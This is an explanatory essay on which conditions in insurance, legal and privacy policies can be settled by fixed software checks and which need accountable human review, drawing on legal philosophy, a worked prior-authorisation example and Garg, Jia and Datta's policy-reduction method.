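# Where Fixed Validation Rules Fall Short and Human Review Is Needed in Law, Medicine and Public Policy

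## What a validation rule can check and what it leaves to people

Automated validation uses software to test a claim, an application or a proposed action against fixed requirements before an organisation acts on it. Tax offices, banks, hospitals and insurers depend on it, and so do companies that let AI agents carry out tasks without a person watching each step. It suits requirements such as a filing deadline or a spending limit. Law, medicine and public policy also impose requirements that a program cannot settle by comparing the fields of a record. A company must disclose what is "material", an insurer pays for what is "medically necessary", and an official grants relief that is "appropriate in the circumstances". A person has to decide whether these terms apply, so an organisation that automates the rest must work out which cases to send to that person and how to tell whether the person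 is really deciding.

### One request and its four conditions

In an invented example, a clinic asks a health insurer to agree in advance to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. Insurers call this advance agreement prior authorisation. The patient is a 52-year-old warehouse worker who has had back pain for five weeks, with intermittent numbness in one foot. The insurer's policy has four conditions: "received within 30 days" of the clinician's order, "code on the covered list", "signed by a licensed clinician", and "medically necessary for this patient".

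Each of these is a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false of a case. The clinician ordered the scan on 3 March and the request arrived 17 days later, on 20 March, so it met the 30-day deadline. A program can check whether the procedure code is on the insurer's list, and it can look up the licence number that comes with the signature in the public register. None of these checks requires any knowledge of back problems, and a clerk and a computer working from the same record should get the same answers.

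Medical necessity, by contrast, is defined in terms of clinical judgement. Cigna's *Medical Necessity Definitions*, published by a large US insurer, applies the term to services that "a physician, exercising prudent clinical judgment, would provide to a patient". Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding Medical Necessity*, a state regulator's guide for consumers, gives much the same wording as the usual definition. Even with the definition in hand, someone still has to judge whether a foot that sometimes goes numb, five weeks in, justifies a scan now or a few more weeks of physiotherapy first, and two competent doctors could disagree.

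A *checkable condition* is one that a validation rule can settle from trustworthy recorded facts. A *judgement condition* is one that requires interpreting, weighing or valuing to settle. The two often appear in the same sentence. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A rule can check whether the disclosure was on time by comparing two timestamps. Whether the conflict was material is a judgement call, and a program that "checks" materiality by looking for any mention of a conflict will certify compliance that nobody assessed.

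### What makes a check fixed

A *validation rule* is a fixed procedure that returns the same pass or fail for the same recorded facts, with no interpretation. *Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) formally defines a validation function as one that assigns True or False to every data set an organisation could conceivably have recorded, including absurd ones with a word where an age should be. The function must return each value at least once, because a test that every data set passes or every data set fails cannot distinguish between them. In practice, van der Loo and de Jonge also allow a third value, "not available", for cases where the record lacks something the test needs. For example, if a clinic leaves the order date blank, a deadline check that needs that date returns neither pass nor fail.

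The function can check only records, not the facts they describe, which is why the definition of a checkable condition includes the word "trustworthy". If the insurer's form has a box marked "clinician is licensed" and the clinic ticks it, a program that tests the box establishes only that the clinic ticked it. Looking up the licence number in the register would provide evidence about the licence itself. Rhodes applies the same test to AI agents. When an agent itself fills in a field, such as one recording that a customer gave consent, a check on that field shows only what the agent entered.

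A condition is checkable if a person can apply it without interpretation, however difficult the work is. Suppose a policy excludes anyone who has had more than two scans of the same region in any twelve-month period over the past decade. Working that out by hand from old invoices might take a clerk all afternoon, but the clerk never has to interpret anything. Whether a scan is necessary, by contrast, is a judgement condition, even when the answer is obvious. If a patient fell off a roof and cannot move her legs, any reader would call the scan necessary within a second, but would do so by understanding what the injury means and what a scan is for. As Rhodes points out, the type of condition depends on the criterion, not the case. Legal philosophers say that general words like "necessary" have open texture, meaning that they are clear in some cases and unsettled in others, and applying them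 takes judgement even in the clear cases.

### A correct program with the wrong test

A deterministic program treats identical records identically. This consistency is useful, and people are often bad at it, but it doesn't ensure that the program tests the right thing.

Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, work through a hypothetical case. A patient comes to the emergency department with chest discomfort, and an AI tool puts the probability of acid reflux at 52%. It gives muscular pain 18% and splits the remaining 30% among three dangerous causes: acute coronary syndrome (18%), a clot in the lung (8%) and a tear in the aorta (4%). The physician requests a CT scan to rule those three out. Suppose the insurer covers the scan when the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. That risk is the probability of each cause multiplied by the 30-day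 risk it carries, added up across all five causes. Half of people with a torn aorta die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days, so a 4% chance of a tear contributes 2 percentage points. Acute coronary syndrome, with a risk of 15%, contributes 2.7 points, and the clot, with a risk of 10%, contributes 0.8. Reflux and muscular pain together add less than a tenth of a point. The total is about 5.6%, well above the threshold, even though reflux is the most likely diagnosis.

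A coverage rule whose only input is the leading diagnosis code uses the 0.1% risk for people who actually have reflux, not this patient's 30% risk, and denies the scan. It will do so every time, even when it runs correctly. A version that approves scans only when a serious cause is more likely than not would also deny this one, because 30% is less than half. The decision should depend on whether the risk is high enough to act on.

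Rules that look sound individually can also contradict each other. Van der Loo and de Jonge give a toy example in which one rule requires every man's income to exceed 2,000 and another requires it to be below 1,000. Software will run both rules without reporting an error, but no record of a man can pass both.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Part of this division matches an older legal distinction between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as law whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and a standard as law whose content is decided when somebody judges a case. *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Monahan and Schwarcz, 2022) illustrates the difference with driving, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty not to exceed a reasonable speed in the circumstances is a standard. A single provision can contain both. The US regulation on employee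 benefit claims (eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations) gives a health plan "a reasonable period of time appropriate to the medical circumstances" to answer a request for treatment, and in the same sentence caps that period at 15 days. A program can enforce the cap, but it cannot tell whether day 12 was reasonable for a patient whose condition was getting worse.

The legal terms match the software terms only loosely. A legal rule can contain a condition that requires judgement. "Signed by the treating physician" looks mechanical, but when three doctors share a patient, someone has to decide which of them counts. Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the difference between rules and standards is one of degree. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard on paper, but if everybody knows the court will follow a particular government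 study, it works almost like a list of banned substances.

Organisations can also replace a standard with a rule. Monahan and Schwarcz document health insurers doing this by writing detailed policies on when they will cover a given treatment. The insurer in the invented case could replace "medically necessary" with "at least six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement". The condition would then be checkable, and the warehouse worker, at week five, would fail it. The insurer would have to judge whether six weeks of physiotherapy is a good stand-in for necessity when writing the rule. It could get this wrong, and checking claims against the rule would not test that judgement.

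*Discretion* is the legal power to choose among outcomes after considering the individual case. It differs from a doctor's judgement of necessity, which aims at the right answer, because an official with discretion may have several permissible answers. Suppose the clinic's computers were down and the request arrived on day 33. The deadline check correctly returns a fail. If the policy lets the insurer's medical director accept late requests for good cause, the director may accept this one. That would be an *exception*, an authorised departure from the result the rule would give. Exceptions can be part of a formal process. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a bank that lists 16 kinds of departure from its corporate lending policy and requires staff to document each one they rely on. Software can often detect that a listed exception may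 apply, but a person still has to decide whether to grant it.

### The three outcomes

The insurer's policy joins its conditions with "and", so a request that fails any one of them is denied. An automated system can pass a completed request, fail it, or *escalate* it, which means stopping and handing it to a person. The *reviewer* is the person who must decide a case that the system has escalated or made a recommendation on.

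| Request | Fixed checks | Medical necessity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, which the policy covers without asking about necessity | All pass | Not required | Automatic pass |
| Back scan with a code that is not on the covered list, no exception available | Code fails | Not reached | Automatic fail |
| Back scan as the clinic filed it | All pass | Open | Escalation |
| Back scan received on day 33, where the policy allows late requests for good cause | Deadline fails | Open | Escalation |

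A blank order date pauses the check rather than producing a fourth outcome. The insurer asks the clinic for the date and runs the check again once it has it. Human reviewers also pause when information is missing. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an insurer's workflow in a simulator for testing AI agents. In that workflow, a nurse can approve a request, pass it up to a physician, or hold it until more information arrives.

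The back scan can never be approved automatically under this policy, because necessity is one of the conditions and passing the three fixed checks means only that the request is complete. An insurer that approves such scans without human review has either dropped the necessity condition for that code, perhaps with good reason, or replaced it with something else, increasingly a model.

### A check, an estimate and a decision

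A fixed check computes whether a condition is met, while a model estimates it. A statistical model trained on old requests might give a 91% probability that a reviewer would find the back scan necessary, and a language model that has the patient's notes might output "medically necessary: yes". Both outputs can be useful, but neither establishes that the scan is necessary. Humpherys and Jones similarly distinguish a predicted diagnosis from an observed one. If the 91% is well calibrated, reviewers would turn down about nine in every hundred requests with that score, and nobody can tell from the score which nine.

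Estimates are easy to mistake for checks, partly because they come out in the same format. Engineers can configure a model so that it nearly always gives the same output for the same input, but that output is still an interpretation. Adding a cut-off doesn't change this. *SAGE* (2026), a system that turns company guidelines into structured records, first runs fixed checks on format. A language model then scores each record from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The system approves the record if every score is at least 4, sends it to a person for a 2 or 3, and rejects it for a 1. The comparison with 4 is a fixed check, but the scores are the model's opinion, so an automatic approval at this stage rests on an estimate.

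Rules described as "checkable" can still require interpretation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that extracts what the paper calls checkable rules from the instructions given to AI agents and has language models score the agents against them. One such rule forbids subjective comments, and the tool marked an airline agent down for telling a customer that her itinerary now made more sense. That is a fair reading of the rule, but another model or person might have allowed the remark.

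*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a clear division of work in software that checks clinical trial reports. When a table shows a count and a percentage, a fixed check recomputes the percentage from the count and the total. To help check whether the footnotes follow the planned analysis, a language model retrieves the relevant passage of the plan and proposes items for review. Only a fixed check or a human reviewer can mark a report as wrong.

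A person's *decision* differs from an estimate because it commits the organisation, and somebody can be asked to answer for it. The decision may well be less accurate than the estimate. If a physician at the insurer looks at the 91%, reads the notes and approves the scan, she is responsible for the approval, whether or not the number persuaded her.

### What "accountable" adds to "human"

Human review adds little when an employee clicks "confirm" on four hundred recommendations a day. For the review to be accountable, a named person must have the authority to decide the case, even against the software's recommendation, and must record reasons that others can examine. The patient must also have a way to challenge the result.

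Under the US regulation on benefit claims, a plan that refuses a claim must give its specific reasons and cite the plan provisions behind them. If it refuses on grounds of medical necessity, it must also explain the clinical judgement as applied to the claimant's circumstances, or offer that explanation free on request. For group health plans, the appeal goes to a named fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to the plan's members. The fiduciary can't be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and may not defer to that decision. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. Its rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a medical-necessity refusal before the insurer issues it. Other laws set their own tests of whether a human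 review was genuine.

If the insurer refuses the warehouse worker's request, she needs a letter that gives reasons her doctor can answer. If the insurer writes that "the numbness is intermittent, there is no weakness, and the notes record no physiotherapy," her doctor can reply that the numbness has become constant since the clinic wrote those notes, and a different physician can review the request. Her doctor would have nothing to reply to if the letter reported only that her request scored below the cut-off.

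## Why some conditions cannot be written as fixed checks

The insurer in the invented case had to send the back scan to a physician because one of its four conditions was "medically necessary". It could try to avoid that step by spelling out the condition in more detail, as many insurers do, but careful drafting helps with only some of the problems that make a condition need human review. A word may have unclear edges or call for a value judgement. The policy may need exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, the record may lack the decisive fact, or two sound rules may conflict.

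### Words with unclear edges

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars and buses are plainly vehicles, but roller skates are a harder case. They make some noise and can knock people over, though much less than a car can, and they don't pollute the air. Settled usage doesn't determine whether they count as vehicles. Hart brought the term "open texture" into legal philosophy to describe such cases.

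Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language who had more extreme cases in mind. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, compares the two. Waismann wrote about events that hardly anyone could anticipate, such as a cat growing to a gigantic size, or a metal that reacts like gold in every chemical test but gives off a new kind of radiation. He concluded that no definition of a word for things in the world can rule out every possible doubt. The lawmakers in Hart's example were thinking only of cars, but they could have thought of roller skates and written a clause about them.

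People who write validation rules mostly encounter Hart's kind of gap, which they can close once someone notices it. Suppose the clinic starts using an AI assistant that attaches the doctor's stored signature to requests overnight. The insurer's program looks up the licence number, finds it valid and passes the request. It is unclear whether the doctor has "signed" the request, but the insurer can settle that with one line in the next version of its policy. Until then, the program will keep passing these requests, and its output will not show that the question has come up. Waismann's gaps can never all be closed, but a tax office or a hospital can ignore most of them because they rarely matter.

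Bix also reads Hart as conceding, at times, that a legal system could fix the meaning of each term with a list of necessary and sufficient conditions and apply the list whatever happened. On this reading, Hart objected that doing so would be bad policy, because the system could no longer adjust its rules to circumstances that the rule-makers had not foreseen. Bix thinks many readers mistakenly take Hart to have shown that judges must have discretion because language is imprecise. If Bix's reading is right, people who say that a condition cannot be written as a fixed check often mean that it can, but that using the check would lead to worse decisions.

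### Words that call for a value judgement

Some words are also hard to define because people disagree about the values behind them. Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, distinguishes these contestable words from ambiguous and vague ones, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In a regulation of "banks", the word is ambiguous because it could mean lenders or the land beside rivers, and a definition clears that up. "Blue" is vague because competent speakers can't agree on some shades, but a drafter can specify a somewhat arbitrary range of wavelengths. "Democracy" is contestable. One person takes it to mean electing representatives and another takes it to mean that citizens decide things directly. They disagree because they value different things, so a definition would just take one side.

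"Medically necessary" is partly vague and partly contestable. If an insurer is unsure how long back pain must last before it counts as persistent, it can pick a number of weeks. But picking a number can't settle whether a small chance of finding something serious justifies the cost of a scan and the risk of a false alarm, because any number will reflect a view about how much that chance is worth.

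Krištofík argues that lawmakers choose such terms to make whoever applies the law exercise a value judgement. A program that gave a plausible answer would still have skipped this step, which the law requires, so the obstacle to automating these terms isn't technical. This argument has the advantage of not depending on how good AI is in a given year. But as Krištofík acknowledges, lawmakers may also use loose wording because they couldn't agree on anything more exact. In those cases nobody has decided that a person's judgement is worth having, and a later legislature could reasonably replace the word with a number.

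Readers don't reliably agree on which words are open-textured. In the main part of an experiment with 26 participants, 20 law students at Maastricht University worked in pairs on articles from four European laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student first marked open-textured words alone, using four questions, one of which was whether the word was value-laden. Agreement within pairs averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose to 0.70 after the students reviewed their partners' lists.

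The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because accepting a word that a colleague has flagged is easier than spotting it. In the first round, students flagged 761 different words, but the pairs agreed on only 106. When both students in a pair called a word open, they rated its openness similarly, usually about one point apart on a five-point scale. An organisation that asks one lawyer to mark the judgement conditions in its policy should therefore expect that lawyer to miss many that a colleague would have caught.

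### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed" to explain how a rule can fail to serve its purpose. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a guide dog that would have bothered nobody, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't keep out pigs or bears. It rests on a generalisation, roughly that dogs disturb diners, which holds most of the time. A minimum driving age of 16 rests on a similar generalisation about age and responsibility, and it keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road while letting plenty of reckless adults drive.

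In Schauer's account, a generalisation becomes a rule when people follow it even where it gives the wrong result. A waiter who considers whether each animal would disturb the diners is using the sign only as a rule of thumb. Schauer also describes a middle position, in which the decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A medical director does this by accepting only a few late requests, because accepting more would make the deadline mean little. A validation rule is at the strict end of the scale because the program has no access to the rule's purpose and can't detect when a case falls outside it.

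Correcting one kind of error is harder to justify than correcting the other. Letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, while turning the pig away extends it to an animal the sign doesn't mention. Schauer notes that an official who extends a rule seems to claim more authority than one who narrows it, though he adds that this depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. An insurance reviewer who waives a requirement therefore usually needs less justification than one who refuses a claim on a ground that isn't in the policy.

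Most legal rules are *defeasible*, meaning that they normally hold but give way to exceptions, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Schauer argues that even the best-drafted rule may fit its purpose perfectly until a case arises that its drafters could not have imagined.

### What formal languages can do

Computer scientists have good tools for the exceptions that people do know about. In prioritised default logic, a programmer writes a general rule and attaches exceptions that override it. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko built Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, on this idea. US tax law gives a simple illustration. People who sell their main home can leave up to $250,000 of the gain out of their taxable income, and many married couples who file a joint return can leave out up to $500,000. In Catala the $250,000 limit is the base case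 and the joint return is an exception. The program tests the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses the value attached to it.
- If none applies, it uses the base case, provided that the base case's own conditions hold.
- If two exceptions of equal rank apply, it stops with an error, because nobody has specified which one prevails.

Statutes are structured much like code written in the Catala language, with a general rule in one paragraph and exceptions several paragraphs later, so a lawyer can compare the code with the text piece by piece. In the user study in *Catala* (2021), lawyers found the code puzzling at first but could mostly follow it after 15 minutes of questions and answers. Many still wouldn't certify that it did exactly what the law required and nothing more. The paper attributes this to the French lawyers being unfamiliar with the US tax code.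 That explanation is plausible, and it implies that certification depends on someone who knows the relevant law well.

Default logic can apply only the exceptions that someone has written. Suppose the insurer's 30-day deadline has one exception, for computer failures, and the clinic's only doctor dies in the week when the request is due. The program finds no listed exception that applies and returns a fail, as it would for a clinic that forgot to send the request. The insurer could add a clause for "other good cause", as people who draft laws often do, but then it would have a judgement condition again. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers the more radical step of making an algorithm the law itself, with its code taking precedence over any explanation in words. A person with an unusual case could then argue only that the law was bad, not that an official had misapplied it.

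Turning a legal text into logic also requires interpretation, even where the text looks precise. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading language models translate ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. Each tree combined yes-or-no conditions with "and", "or" and their negations, and ended in a single legal result, such as whether the law prohibits a practice. Vernie and Grabmair then used a solver, a program that searches combinations of conditions, to find every one on which two trees gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough shared concepts to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Pairs that shared more structure were hardly more likely to agree.

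Some disagreements came from mistakes. EU consumer law treats a contract term as unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually, and in some cases the business must prove that they did. One model treated that burden of proof as an extra condition the consumer had to meet. Other disagreements were about how to interpret the law. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models exempted any law-enforcement use, while four also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about how to read the same clause.

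The models received each article without the surrounding law or official guidance, so a careful legal team would probably produce fewer discrepancies. Comparing versions is still a good way to find hidden choices before a program goes into use. It can't reveal an error that every version shares, and Vernie and Grabmair also found one of those.

### Facts that are missing or come from an interested party

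A program can't check a condition, however clear, if the record doesn't contain the relevant fact. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes how a red-light camera can run without any human involvement. The camera photographs the car, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner, and a machine prints and posts a ticket. If the owner's daughter was driving, the ticket goes to the wrong person even though every step worked correctly.

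Sensors cannot detect some facts, such as a person's state of mind. Many crimes require the person to have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a log of speeds or payments gives only indirect evidence of that. Lawmakers sometimes avoid this problem by dropping the requirement. A person commits a strict liability offence, such as speeding, simply by doing the act. This makes the offence much easier to check, but a driver misled by a faulty speedometer is then as guilty as one who was racing.

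In other cases, as with the ticked box marked "clinician is licensed", the fact is in the record only because somebody with an interest in the result put it there. The clinic that wants to carry out the back scan may write "physiotherapy tried without success" in the notes. The insurer could check this by asking for the physiotherapist's attendance records, which would be better evidence of the visits, though not of whether they helped. The numbness in the patient's foot is harder to check because the record depends on what she felt and how she described it. More data would resolve the doubt about the visits, but someone has to decide how far to believe her account of the numbness.

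### Sound rules that conflict

Suppose a man asks a council's social services department for its file on his family. One rule entitles him to see records about himself. Another protects the neighbour who reported in confidence that she had heard a child screaming. Both rules are worth keeping, and they conflict only because of the facts of this case, whereas two data checks that contradict each other contain a mistake that should be corrected. Blacking out the neighbour's name won't protect her if hers is the only house close enough to hear the screaming.

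The council could rank confidentiality above access and have a program apply the ranking. That would work well for a man who is merely curious, but badly for one who needs the report to defend himself in court against losing his children. The official has to weigh how much the man needs the information against how much danger the neighbour is in, and both vary from case to case. Software can still help by detecting the conflict. If a Catala program stops with an error when two exceptions of equal rank apply, the error alerts someone that a choice is needed.

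### Fifty-two ways to enforce a speed limit

Programmers can turn even a speed limit into different fixed checks. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. *Strict-ish liability*, a post about the experiment on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a car records its speed every second and stays above the limit for ten minutes, a program that tickets every reading issues 600 tickets, while one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one.

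The programmers agreed on comparing the car's speed with the limit, but they differed over questions that police officers had always settled themselves, such as when one offence ends and another begins, and whether to let off a driver who is barely over the limit. The second question mattered even on this commute, because hills pushed the car over the limit when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit.

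Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. Some were told to implement the letter of the law, while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Because the students had no legal training and worked on a single trip in one Toyota Prius, the experiment is weak evidence of how much professional developers would vary. It is better evidence that the choices exist and that a programmer will make them if nobody else does. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when Hartzog and a colleague presented the work at the conference, they warned against leaving such details to contractors, since the decisions belong to somebody with the authority to make rules.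 Only one of the programmers wanted to drive on roads policed by her own program, and she wanted a secret exemption for herself.

A legislature could answer the counting question in a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that speeding requires human judgement in every case. In their later article, Hartzog and his co-authors argue more broadly that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming officials would be lenient and catch only some violators, so enforcing every violation changes what the law does. They propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should keep or add human involvement at another. Designers of automated systems sometimes deliberately depart from the written rule. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of a tenth or two-tenths of a second, and *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and its enforcement in baseball's automated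 system for calling balls and strikes.

### When a rough rule is worth having

An organisation can be right to use a rule even when it knows the rule will give the wrong result in some cases. According to Kaplow's economic analysis, rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use because both the people deciding how to act and those who later judge the case must interpret them each time. The case for writing a rule is therefore stronger the more often a question comes up.

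Suppose a physician's review of a request for a back scan costs the insurer $60. Writing a rule based on six weeks of physiotherapy would cost $87,000 in research and expert meetings, and applying it would cost $2 a request. The rule would save $58 a request and recover its initial cost after 1,500 requests. For an insurer with 20,000 requests in a year, review would cost $1.2 million and the rule $127,000. For a rare procedure with 200 requests, review would cost $12,000 and the rule $87,400.

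These figures leave out the cost of wrong decisions. If the rule makes 6 more mistakes per 100 requests than physicians do, and each mistake costs patients and the insurer $500 on average, that adds $30 a request, and the rule needs about 3,100 requests to pay for itself. At 12 more mistakes per 100, the added cost is $60 a request, which is more than the rule saves, so it would never pay for itself. Frequency is therefore a good guide only where the cases are similar enough for one rule to fit most of them.

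Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A clinic that knows about the six-week rule can tell the warehouse worker on the day of her visit that the insurer will refuse the scan, but under a standard it would have to guess.

### Would more detailed rules remove the need for judgement?

An insurer whose simple rule makes too many mistakes can write a more detailed one. A requirement of six weeks of physiotherapy could be cut to two weeks for patients with numbness and dropped for patients with a history of cancer. Each refinement corrects some wrong decisions, and software can apply a thousand refinements as easily as ten. The ability to keep refining rules is a serious objection to relying on human review, and the objection is largely correct for common, well-understood cases.

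Adding detail to a rule doesn't make it work for every case because, as Kaplow emphasises, how detailed a rule is and when its content is fixed are separate matters. A forty-page rule is more complex than a one-line rule, but somebody still fixed the content of both before seeing the case. Bix imagines a drafter who spends hours listing dozens of objects that might turn up in a park and deciding which of them are vehicles. The cases this drafter fails to foresee are fewer and stranger, closer to Waismann's giant cat than to Hart's roller skates. Some always remain, though, and each new clause adds another word to define.

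In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went further, predicting that lawmakers would set a broad objective and machines would turn it into "micro-directives", specific instructions for each person in each situation. A driver, for example, would see a speed limit calculated from the weather, the traffic and the driver's own experience, instead of one fixed number on a sign. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and nearly as well tailored as a standard. Micro-directives would also weaken the cost argument for standards, since a machine could produce a new instruction for almost nothing.

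Micro-directives would take much of the judgement out of individual cases, but people would still have to set the objective, as Casey and Niblett accept. To calculate a driver's speed limit, a machine needs a figure for how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury, and that figure can't be derived from traffic data. The machine would also need the relevant facts, including ones that no sensor records, and its risk estimates would be least reliable for situations unlike those in its data. A driver rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital might get a limit that made sense for every other car on the road, so someone would have to be able to hear the driver's objection afterwards.

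Another option is to learn the rule from people's past decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen et al., 2026) uses court data to investigate whether magistrate judges follow something like an algorithm, and whether they are consistent with themselves and each other. Where judges are that consistent, a program could reproduce their decisions, including their mistakes. The paper makes no claim about whether rules or standards are preferable.

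Psychiatry has been replacing judgement with detailed criteria for decades. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association added explicit checklists to its diagnostic manual, the DSM, largely because psychiatrists who saw the same patient often reached different diagnoses. A diagnosis of major depression now requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. In field trials of the fifth edition, DSM-5, pairs of clinicians in the United States and Canada interviewed the same patients separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. Counting symptoms is easy, but the clinicians also had to judge whether a patient's loss of interest was marked and whether the distress was clinically significant.

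Better agreement would not have shown that the diagnoses were right. DSM-5 dropped the previous edition's rule that clinicians should usually not diagnose major depression in the first two months after a bereavement unless the symptoms were especially severe. Suppose a widow has had five of the symptoms, none of them extreme, since her husband died five weeks ago. Two clinicians could agree completely on her diagnosis under either edition, but that diagnosis could change from no major depression under the old criteria to major depression under the new ones.

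## Separating checkable conditions from the rest

Even detailed policies usually mix checkable conditions with judgement conditions. Software can settle the checkable ones and pass only the remaining questions to human reviewers, so an organisation doesn't have to automate the whole policy or review every case by hand. Computer scientists have had a sound method for working out the remaining questions since 2011, but it relies on someone first sorting the conditions correctly, which is hard for both people and language models.

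### Reducing a policy to its open questions

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) designed the method in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* for organisations that have to show they followed privacy law. Their main example is the US health privacy rule, which limits when a hospital or insurer may pass on a patient's information. Commercial tools could already flag suspicious entries in a hospital's logs, but they didn't help an auditor decide which entries broke the rule, even where the law gave objective criteria.

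The method starts from a policy written in logic, with predicates joined by "and" and "or". Garg and colleagues call a predicate *objective* if a program can decide it from the log, and *subjective* if it needs human input. These categories are close to checkable conditions and judgement conditions. An *atom* is a predicate applied to particular people or things. For example, applying the predicate "is the doctor of" to two people gives the atom "Dr Osei is the doctor of Ms Lind".

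Every atom in the log is true, false or unknown. Subjective atoms are unknown until a person decides them. Objective atoms can also be unknown, perhaps because the event hasn't happened yet or another department holds the record.

Garg and colleagues write the central operation as reduce(L, φ) = φ′. L is the log, φ (the Greek letter phi) is the policy, and φ′ is the *residual*, the part of the policy that the log can't settle. For a single case it works like this:

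1. The program replaces each atom that the log settles with "true" or "false" and leaves the unknown atoms as they are.
2. It then simplifies the result. "True and X" becomes X, "false and X" becomes false, "true or X" becomes true, and "false or X" becomes X.
3. If only "true" is left, the case complies with the policy. If only "false" is left, it doesn't. Anything else is the residual.

Suppose the insurer in the invented case accepts late requests for good cause. Its policy is then "(received within 30 days or good cause) and code on the list and signed by a licensed clinician and medically necessary". For the request that arrived after 17 days, this reduces to "medically necessary". For a request that arrived on day 33, it reduces to "good cause and medically necessary", so the reviewer has two questions to answer. If the code isn't on the list, the whole policy reduces to "false" and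 the request needs no human review.

The program can run again on the residual when new facts enter the log. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that requires an organisation to answer a patient's request for her own records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. On day 7 the log contains no reply, but the deadline hasn't passed, so the obligation stays in the residual. On day 11 Bob, who works in the records department, sends her a message. The program confirms Bob's role and the date. An auditor must decide whether the message contains Alice's record, and whether Bob's department could feasibly have answered on day 3 or day 7.

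### One message under a disclosure policy

Another of their policies allows an organisation to send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented.

The policy applies to every possible message, and there are infinitely many, so a program can't check them all. Instead, it searches the log for sent messages that carry health information, applies the policy to each, and keeps a clause in the residual for messages that turn up later. This works only if a program can tell which messages the policy covers. In three of the 84 clauses of the health privacy rule that Garg and colleagues studied, identifying the relevant cases takes judgement, so they treat the affected part of each clause as one large question for a person.

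Suppose a hospital sends a message about a patient's medications and labels its purpose "test". The program finds that the recipient is the patient's doctor, and it finds no earlier consent. The policy then becomes "(true and 'test' is a kind of treatment) or false", which simplifies to "'test' is a kind of treatment". Garg and colleagues assume that a program can read the purpose label but can't work out which purposes count as treatment. A reviewer may have to find out whether "test" refers to a blood test or to a trial run of the hospital's new messaging software.

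The residual changes with the facts in the log:

| Recipient is the patient's doctor | Earlier consent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None, and the log is complete | Is "test" a kind of treatment? |
| No | None, and the log is complete | Nothing, because the message broke the policy |
| Yes or no | Recorded | Nothing, because the policy allowed the message |
| No | None found, but the log may have gaps | Did the patient consent? |

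When the recipient isn't the doctor and the patient never consented, the purpose no longer matters, so the reviewer isn't asked about it. In the last row, somebody can answer the remaining question by finding a form, without making a judgement. Garg and colleagues prove that once the log records whether each objective atom is true or false, the program can simplify the residual to "true", "false" or a combination of subjective atoms. An organisation should therefore look for missing facts before it gives a case to a reviewer, as the insurer does when it asks the clinic for a missing order date.

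### What the proofs guarantee

Garg and colleagues prove three properties of the reduce operation. *Termination* means every run finishes, even though the number of possible messages is infinite. *Correctness* means the residual and the original policy always give the same verdict, whatever facts arrive later, so a reviewer who answers only the remaining questions reaches the same result as one who works through the whole policy with the same log. *Minimality* means the residual contains only atoms from the original policy that the log leaves unknown, so no reviewer has to look up something the log already settles.

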